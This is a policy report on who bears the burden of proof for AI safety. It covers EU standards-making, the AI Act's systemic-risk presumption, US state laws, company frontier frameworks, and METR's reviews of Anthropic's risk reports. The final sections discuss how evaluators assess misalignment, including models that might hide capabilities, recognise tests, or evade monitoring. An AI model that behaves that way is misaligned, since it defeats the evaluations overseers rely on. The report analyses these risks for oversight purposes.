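A committee can defend itself more simply by requiring some evidence, or at least a specific mechanism, before it multiplies a harm's probability by its severity. In this report's terms, that is a burden of production, and Bostrom's mugger would fail to meet it. The exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but without one, anyone can dictate the rules by imagining a severe enough harm.

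The requirement doesn't exclude every such argument. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a pub wants a pint and appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it. This argument relies on a mechanism that doesn't involve magic. But by the same mechanism, refusing the pint might also affect the future, and nobody can tell whether for better or worse.

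Supporters of work on existential risks, those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, are often accused of falling for Pascal's mugging, which means letting a tiny chance of an enormous harm dictate what they do. The EA Forum compares their case to voting. One vote will almost certainly not decide a national election, but people understand how it could, and hardly anyone calls voting a mugging. The worked example also doesn't depend on minute probabilities, since it started from 1%. Researchers who estimate the dangers of advanced AI usually give figures far above one in a quadrillion, though those figures may be flawed in other ways.

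### Inductive risk

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists must themselves weigh the consequences of error. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought the strength required should depend on how bad a mistake would be. The claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison should need much stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

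If wrongly calling a product safe is as bad as wrongly calling it dangerous, it makes sense to call it safe once it is more than 50% likely to be safe. If wrongly calling it safe is 50 times as bad, the required probability rises to about 98%.

Scientists usually have the opposite preference. When they test whether a substance causes cancer, they start by assuming it doesn't, and they set their statistical tests so that they rarely report a link that isn't there. In effect, this puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects harm. The convention keeps mistakes out of textbooks, but a regulator who adopts it may leave a dangerous product on sale.

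Testing AI models involves a similar choice. The laboratory could lower the score at which it flags a model, so that it missed only 2% of dangerous models but wrongly flagged 40% of safe ones. A model that passed would then have a 0.03% chance of being dangerous, just below the threshold. But 3,960 of the 9,900 safe models in the example would fail, up from 495. No experiment can show which cut-off is right, because that depends on how much harm people will accept to avoid holding back safe models.

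Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let whoever is responsible make the decision. Isaac Levi argued that accepting a claim as true differs from acting on it, and that the standards for belief need not depend on practical consequences. Someone can believe a mushroom is edible and still not serve it to guests. According to Steel, the most common objection to the argument from inductive risk is that it treats accepting a hypothesis as the same thing as acting on it. He adds that writers who use the argument to defend precaution have mostly not answered this objection.

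Jeffrey's advice works well for the cut-off, because the laboratory can report how many dangerous models it misses and how many safe ones it flags at each score, and the committee can choose. But Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that the evidence supports that figure. Heather Douglas strengthened the argument in 2000 by looking at decisions that scientists make much earlier. In studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. Somebody had to classify the doubtful slides before anyone could calculate a probability. A laboratory testing an AI model also has to classify doubtful answers, such as partly correct instructions for making a weapon, and it can't refer every one to a committee.

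Douglas's argument shows that values can affect the data, but not that scientists should favour a finding of danger at every step. John Harris and Søren Holm warn that people who systematically discount evidence of safety will form distorted beliefs, which may eventually do more harm than good. If the pathologist, the statistician and the regulator each add a margin for caution without telling the others, nobody will know how cautious the final answer is.

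Toxicologists often add caution as a separate step. They find a dose that is acceptable in animals and divide it by a standard factor, usually 100, to allow for differences between animals and people and for other unknowns. The factor is a precaution rather than a finding about the substance, and regulators can replace it when better data arrive. An AI standard could likewise require laboratories to publish a model's measured score and then apply a stated safety margin before deciding whether the model passes. A developer that disagreed could challenge the measurement with evidence or argue openly that the margin was too large.

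## How AI safety standards are written and challenged

A safety margin of this kind would most naturally go into a standard from one of two committees. The first is SC 42, the subcommittee on artificial intelligence that ISO and IEC run jointly. The second is JTC 21, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021 and which is writing the harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. That law, passed in 2024, puts many of its duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider is whoever develops such a system or sells it under their own name, and this report calls the provider the developer.

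### What the committees have published

By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, while JTC 21 had published 18 and was developing 35 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). Many of these standards define terms or explain how to measure things like the quality of training data. The table lists those most closely related to severe risks from general-purpose models, which, like the models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of tasks.

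| Text | Status in July 2026 | Bearing on severe risks from general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | Published in 2023 | Indirect, through the company's own risk process |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568, risks in generative AI | In development | Closest in subject, but its title promises only guidance |
| ISO/IEC 25870, data for reporting AI incidents | In development | Useful once something has gone wrong |
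| EN 18286, quality management | Published in 2026 | Written for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems |
| prEN 18228, risk management | In development | Covers health, safety and fundamental rights, again for those rules |

ISO/IEC 42001 describes how a company should organise its work on AI. A company can earn a certificate for having a sound process and still release a dangerous model.

SC 42 has also approved a project on evaluating large language models, which will cover testing, bias and risk management. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, includes it among summaries of about 20 projects at the two committees. None of the summaries mentions loss of control, models that hide their abilities, or help with making weapons.

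In Europe this follows from the Commission's request, which covers only high-risk systems. The EU deals with the gravest risks from general-purpose models in a separate Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets part of that code. A general-purpose model can still come under the standards indirectly, for example if a company builds applicant-ranking software on it. The company would then have to check for problems such as bias against older applicants, but the standards would give it no reason to test whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

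### From request to citation

EN 18286 was the first AI standard to complete the European standards process, which allows objections at five stages. It covers quality management, including how a provider documents its designs, tests its systems and deals with faults.

| Stage | Who can object | On what ground | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Member states, by voting in a committee, and CEN and CENELEC, by declining | Any | The Commission may have to change or drop the request |
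| Drafting | Experts on the committee | Anything in the text | The editor proposes an answer, which the group can reconsider |
| Public enquiry | Anyone, through a national standards body | Anything in the text | Comments can change the text, and the national bodies' votes can defeat it |
| Assessment | The Commission | The text does not meet the law or the request | No citation |
| After citation | A member state or the European Parliament | The text does not fully meet the legal requirements it aims to cover | The Commission keeps, restricts or withdraws the citation |

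The Commission made its first request in May 2023, before the AI Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. A second request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a Council of the EU paper.

Seven Commission officials have registered as observers on JTC 21. They explain the law to the experts but do not vote or write the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

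When experts comment on a draft, its editor proposes an answer to each comment. That answer stands unless someone who disagrees asks for reconsideration by a deadline.

The draft of EN 18286 failed its enquiry, which closed at the end of January 2026. Too few national bodies voted for it, and it also missed a second threshold that weights votes by population. They voted it down even though the Commission had been pressing for what CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* calls "long-overdue standards". The enquiry produced 1,288 comments, and JTC 21 scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to deal with the requests for reconsideration. CEN and CENELEC had published the standard by July.

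Next, the Commission assesses whether a standard satisfies the law and the request. For AI, its own staff do this using a checklist. The checklist requires, for example, that tests be reproducible and that the wording leave no room for arbitrary choices. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard but cannot rewrite its technical content.

It had already ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 for this part of the act, partly because the two texts use different concepts of risk. ISO's management standards generally deal with risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the act deals with harm to people. Software that wrongly rejects an applicant harms that person even if the company loses nothing.

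Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026. That was about three years and five months after the first request.

A member state or the European Parliament can still challenge the standard by filing a formal objection under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation. The objector must explain in detail where the standard falls short of the legal requirements. A trade union or a rival company cannot file an objection itself and must persuade a government or the Parliament to do so. The objector bears the burden of persuading the Commission, which also approved the standard. The citation remains in place until the Commission decides.

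If CEN and CENELEC deliver no standards, or inadequate ones, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the European Commission write its own rules, called common specifications. These give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard but are harder to depart from, because under the act as passed in 2024, a provider that does so must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning any common specifications and might fill the gaps with guidance. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

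### How the presumption moves the burden

Suppose two companies sell applicant-ranking software once the high-risk rules apply, and an authority doubts the quality management of both. The first company produces evidence that it has followed EN 18286. The authority must then presume that the company meets the act's quality management requirements, unless the authority shows that the company did not follow the standard or that the standard falls short of the act. The second company uses its own methods, so it has to show that they meet all of those requirements. If the evidence is evenly balanced, only the first company counts as compliant.

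A European Commission request limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements that a cited standard covers. EN 18286 therefore does not help a provider show that its data are good enough or that a person can properly supervise the system. An authority can also act against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people.

For some systems, having no standard leads to stricter checks. Under the 2024 text, a provider of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, can assess its own system if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise an outside body must assess it. For most other high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own system whether or not it has applied such standards or specifications.

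The presumption also makes losing an argument in committee matter more. Suppose someone asks JTC 21 to include outside testing in the risk management standard, and the committee leaves it out because the evidence is evenly balanced. If the Commission then cites the standard, authorities must presume that a company that follows it manages its risks adequately, even without an outside test. An authority that thinks the test is necessary then has to prove what the proposer could not prove in committee. The Commission is supposed to catch such gaps when it assesses the standard, but it would have the same balanced evidence.

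### What the delays changed

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two. A small group of experts already active on JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for comment. A draft that passed its public enquiry could skip the formal vote that normally follows, with comments from the enquiry held over for the next version.

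The second measure weakens objections considerably. Suppose a laboratory reports during the enquiry that a test gives unreliable results, but the draft still gets enough votes. CEN and CENELEC would publish the draft with the flaw, and if the Commission also missed the problem, providers could rely on the test until a new edition replaced it. CEN and CENELEC point out that the enquiry remains open to everyone, but a comment is worth less if nobody has to act on it before publication. National bodies can still stop a draft if enough of them object, as the failed vote on EN 18286 shows.

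On 29 June 2026 the EU Council gave final approval to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendments postponed the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). High-risk AI in products such as medical devices has until August 2028.

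Without the change, the main high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, 11 weeks before the Commission cited the first standard. Providers would have had to show compliance entirely by their own methods, which would have been hard on small companies because they can't easily pay lawyers and engineers to interpret vague legal requirements.

But the act did not make the duties depend on standards, since the presumption is only one way to show compliance. By postponing the duties, legislators treated missing standards as a reason to leave systems unregulated for longer. Companies that dislike the rules now have more reason to prolong the drafting of the next standards, whether or not any company did so this time. If other standards are still missing in December 2027, providers will have to comply without them unless legislators postpone the duties again.

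In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation that would set clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests and clarify when common specifications can serve as a fallback. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission expects the average time to develop a standard to fall from six years to four. EN 18286 took less than four years but still missed the original date.

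A more useful idea for AI is to let interim documents support a claim of conformity while a committee works on the full standard. These documents would be similar to ISO and IEC's Publicly Available Specifications, but with legal force. The Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal.

### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. The group asked the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations, and to have consultants name their clients.

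The best evidence on membership is a spring 2025 survey, which 146 of 195 eligible participants answered. The Commission says it shows that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. ETUC's newsletter notes that the sample may not be representative. If 74 of the 146 respondents came from these groups, the groups' share of the whole committee could be anywhere from 38% to 63%, depending on how many of the 49 people who didn't reply belong to them. Some of the independents may be consultants with industry clients, which is why the complaint asked for client names.

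Headcounts are also a poor measure of who has the time to draft. The EU gives a total of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. That money covers all European standards, not just AI. Small Business Standards, one of the four, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286 and the risk management standard. The environmental organisation seems to follow the AI work without taking much part in technical discussions.

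Outsiders cannot check much of this. CEN and CENELEC's internal platform records which national body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. Under their code of conduct, participants may not reveal who said what without consent, unless it is in the official minutes, which are not public. In an earlier letter to the campaigners, the European Commission (2025) defended this by citing data protection and copyright, and noted that anyone can ask to take part through their national body.

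In reply to the inquiry, CEN and CENELEC said their rules keep working documents within the organisations that cooperate on a standard. They also said they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. These help people learn which drafts exist, but people need to see both an objection and the committee's reply to judge whether the committee answered it properly. In the dispute over ML-KEM, critics of the IETF's chairs could at least read every message and count the objectors themselves.

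The Commission also argued against applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs. That is a good reason not to ban those companies' employees, but a weak reason to keep their employers secret, since disclosure would exclude nobody.

Its legal argument is stronger. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited, and that the ruling therefore does not extend to drafts and minutes. By the time a standard is cited, however, the chance to influence its text has passed.

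The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her office publicised the request two days later in European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, but the proposed Standardisation Regulation includes transparency requirements that would have legal force if the Parliament and the Council keep them.

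## What AI laws and company frameworks require developers to show

The harmonised standards being developed in Europe do not cover the most serious dangers of general-purpose models. Requirements for evidence about those dangers come from a few laws and from AI companies' own policies. Nearly all of them make the developer produce the evidence. They differ more in how good the evidence must be and whether a developer without it must stop.

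### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk arising from the capabilities of the most advanced models. These developers must test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Nobody can measure systemic risk directly, so the act uses computing power as a stand-in. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 ×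 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴, so the presumption does not apply.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The act's preamble, in a passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, gives the reason that developers plan training and allocate computing power in advance, so they know early. The notification can arrive before the model is finished.

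The developer can try to rebut the presumption at the same time. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, it might show that it used its computing power inefficiently and that the model is far behind the leading ones. If the developer cannot demonstrate that its model is an exception, the Commission must reject the arguments, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The developer thus bears the burden of persuasion and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Like the presumption for miners with ten years underground, this one uses a fact that is easy to check in place of one that is hard to prove.

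Below the threshold, the burden of proof is on the Commission. It can still designate a model as having systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model qualifies, though it has to explain its reasons. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from the developer, and the Commission can test the model itself. Independent experts can therefore prompt an investigation before they have proof.

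The Commission can require new safeguards against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The act also lets it restrict or withdraw a model. But a developer that fails to rebut the presumption may still release its model if it carries out the extra duties. Those duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the act gave the Commission the power to fine developers from August 2026.

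### Judging the risk before going ahead

The EU AI Act does not specify how safe a model with systemic risk has to be. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closer. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta refused. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the act, and other developers have to show compliance some other way.

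A signatory must decide in advance what would make a risk acceptable. It defines measurable tiers of capability for each risk and leaves a safety margin in case its tests are wrong or its safeguards fail. It then assesses the model for four dangers in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It may go on developing, releasing or using the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess, or hold the model back.

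So the default is to stop, which is not the case under any current American law. The weakness is that the developer writes the criteria and is the first to apply them, so a developer that sets generous tiers will pass more easily. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, receives the developer's reasoning and can dispute it, but only after the developer has made its decision.

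The code also normally requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. A developer that goes without one must treat the missing evidence as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, whereas it would help the developer under a rule that required proof of danger.

### How SB 1047 changed its standard

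California came close to enacting a general duty on developers to prevent catastrophe. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, and it was aimed at "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The wording of the central duty became weaker over the next six months:

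- In the first version, a developer could escape most of the duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one.
- By the summer, the developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill specified that this did not mean certainty.
- In August, the duty became one of taking "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model.

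The model from the earlier worked example passed a test that misses one dangerous model in five. Its developer could hardly exclude the possibility of danger on that evidence alone. People could disagree about whether it had reasonable assurance. But it might well have taken reasonable care, because that standard concerns the developer's conduct. A company meets it by running the tests a careful company would run, even if the results leave considerable doubt about the model.

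The change also affected what the state would have to prove in court. It would probably have had to prove a violation under any version. But under "reasonable assurance" it could have pointed to a gap in the developer's evidence, whereas under "reasonable care" it would have had to show that a careful developer would have filled it. Courts have applied "reasonable care" for generations, which was one argument for the amendment.

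The August amendments also removed the threat of perjury charges and restricted the penalties the state could seek before harm occurred. The final bill still prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. That is a good objection to a threshold with no exceptions. The EU addresses this by letting the Commission designate smaller models, but SB 1047 had no close equivalent.

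### The state laws that passed

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million.

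SB 53 sets no acceptable level of risk and requires no official to approve a release, so developers carry only a burden of production. A developer that honestly published thin evidence and followed its own framework could release the model and still comply.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the state has already opened registration for the companies the act covers.

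Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring an independent audit of the developer's work, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers' duties on frameworks and audits start a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

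Law firms describe the audit slightly differently. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls it an audit of AI models, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it a safety audit. Skadden and Latham & Watkins describe an audit of the developer's compliance, which is narrower. A compliance auditor can confirm that a company ran every test it promised to run, but judging whether those tests could have found a dangerous capability takes different skills.

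These three laws hold developers to their own frameworks, which gives a developer a reason to promise less. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has accused Anthropic of something like this. One of his complaints, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. A company may have an innocent reason to keep its more ambitious voluntary targets out of a legally binding document, since it could be fined for missing them, but the public then gets a legal guarantee only of the less ambitious version.

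The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models everywhere. Congress could still replace them. In autumn 2026, a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin complained that it seemed to set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block a model. If he is right, the burden of persuasion would have rested on the government, as it did on EPA for existing chemicals. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

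### The proposed ban

At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law.

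An outright prohibition is stricter than any burden of proof, because nobody has to show that a particular system is dangerous before the law forbids it. The remaining dispute is whether a system meets the definition. The title of Reason's article suggests that critics think the listed traits already describe products on sale, so much would depend on how officials interpret the list. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

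### "Cannot rule out"

The leading AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, before any of these laws existed. A framework typically names a dangerous capability and commits the company to stronger safeguards for any model that has it. The company must also decide what to do when it is unsure whether a model has the capability.

Suppose a company's experts think there is a 10% chance that a new model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. If the company's framework requires action only when someone has shown the danger, the company can release the model with its ordinary safeguards, because a 10% chance is far from proof. If the framework requires action unless the company can rule the danger out, the company must apply stronger safeguards. Both rules lead to the same decision when the chance is one in a million or 99%, but experts' estimates for a new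 model often fall somewhere in between.

A "cannot rule out" test puts the burden of persuasion on whoever believes the model is safe and sets a high standard of proof. Without the high standard, the model in this example would pass easily because it is 90% likely to be harmless.

Anthropic applied such a test on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had not concluded that the model had reached the capability threshold that made these safeguards compulsory, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In one trial, people planned how they would acquire a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic estimated that a factor of up to 2.8 would keep the added risk acceptable and that a factor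 of five would not. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to that limit to rely on.

The consequence was fairly mild. Anthropic released the model with tighter security against theft and new filters that block dangerous questions about weapons. The burden fell mainly on Anthropic and on users whose harmless questions the filters blocked by mistake. A company can accept a demanding test more readily when failing it means adding safeguards than when it means not releasing the model.

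In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version. It explained that its models now passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but that passing them did not show the risk was high either. Under a "cannot rule out" test, that uncertainty always triggers the prescribed response. If the response is to stop, a company could stop indefinitely without learning whether it needed to.

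The new policy relies on judgement and regular published reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as its basic design principle and thinks the change broke promises that people had relied on. Calvin objects more specifically that Anthropic gave up its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not provide enough assurance about the risk. In his reply, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise the whole industry's standards much more effectively if it stays at the frontier. That may be a good reason to keep going, but missing evidence no longer obliges Anthropic to stop, so the default, in this report's terms, has changed.

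OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires sufficient safeguards before the release of any model that reaches its "High" threshold. The company has applied safeguards earlier than this requires. When it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied the safeguards for biological risks without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. In February 2026 it did the same for hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex, because it could not rule the capability out. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions that include announcing the change publicly. OpenAI could therefore lower its requirements because of a competitor's behaviour, which is not evidence about the safety of its own model.

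Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests set to trigger before a model reaches a critical capability. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered the warning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in August 2025, and the company added precautions while it continued to investigate. Its September 2025 framework requires a review of the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough, before the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability. An early warning is easier to apply than "cannot rule out" because it only requires checking whether a score exceeds a set number. The difficulty is setting that number low enough to leave time to respond.

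| Instrument and status | Who must produce evidence | Standard | Who judges | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, above 10²⁵ operations (in force) | Developer, to escape the classification | Demonstrate that the model poses no systemic risk | European Commission | Extra duties, but release is allowed |
| AI Act, below the threshold (in force) | Commission, sometimes after an alert | Capabilities or impact comparable to the most advanced models | European Commission | No extra duties |
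| Code of Practice (in use, voluntary) | Developer | Acceptable risk, with a safety margin | Developer, then the AI Office | Developer may not go ahead |
| California SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Developer, then the state in court | Reasonable care, and no unreasonable risk | Courts | Release, unless the state proves a violation |
| California SB 53 (in force) and New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | Publish a framework and follow it | Attorney general and courts | Fines, but release is allowed |
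| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, audits from 2028) | Developer, with an outside auditor | Compliance with its duties | Auditor, then the attorney general and courts | Fines, but release is allowed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Nobody has to prove danger | Whether the system falls within the ban | Federal authorities | Ban applies to whatever the definition covers |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 decision of May 2025 (policy since replaced) | Company | Danger clearly ruled out | Company | Stronger safeguards |
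| Anthropic, third version of its policy | Company | A strong argument that risk is low | Company, with some outside review | No automatic stop |
| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | Company | Model has reached "High", or in practice might have | Company | In practice, stronger safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, framework of September 2025 | Company | Early-warning score, then a safety case | Company | Further investigation and precautions |

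### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Under most of these laws and frameworks, the developer assesses its own evidence before anyone else does. Anthropic has also let METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, examine its reasoning, and METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's assessments.

The practice began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developer did not intend, was "very low, but not fully negligible". The next report, in February 2026, argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was also very low. METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

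According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers three kinds of danger, treating misalignment the most formally. The misalignment part builds on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities they can hide. Another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely".

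Anthropic supports that last claim with four weaker ones. Experience with earlier models and the company's own alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely". The way it trained the models, and experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, each make it only "somewhat unlikely". As with repeated tests, the four add up to a strong case only if they would not all fail for the same reason, such as a model recognising tests. Anthropic acknowledges among the report's limitations that models may do this more often than it believes.

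In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and its alignment training, which is meant to give models the intended aims. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

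That doubt is the most serious part of the review. If a method would give a low risk estimate whether the risk was low or high, the estimate is not evidence that the risk is low. The examples that Anthropic left out of the public report also led the reviewers to think its monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version would have had too much confidence in that monitoring.

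Whether Anthropic met its burden therefore depends on the standard of proof. The reviewers' best guess would be enough if Anthropic had to show only that low risk was more likely than not, but it failed if it had to rule out dangerous misalignment. A safety argument that rests on limited capabilities also will not hold for long, because developers are working to remove the limits. For a more capable model, developers will have to make the argument again with better evidence about safeguards and alignment, where the reviewers found it weakest.

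Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented but did not alter their conclusions. A reviewer who works under a possible veto still has a reason to be tactful, so the bluntness of the published verdict counts in METR's favour.

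METR had far more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from models automating research. But it thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July. Under the test Anthropic used in May 2025, a plausible crossing would have been enough to trigger a response.

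The extra access made the evidence harder to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could state its conclusions about risk freely and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic's reason is serious, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could itself add to the danger. But METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who might interpret it differently cannot see it.

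## Arguments over who should bear the burden for AI safety

METR could judge Anthropic's evidence only because Anthropic chose to share it. Some people would require every developer of a powerful model to persuade someone that it is safe enough before releasing it. Others think whoever proposes a restriction should have to show harm first. Under a compromise, critics would describe a plausible route to severe harm and developers would respond with evidence.

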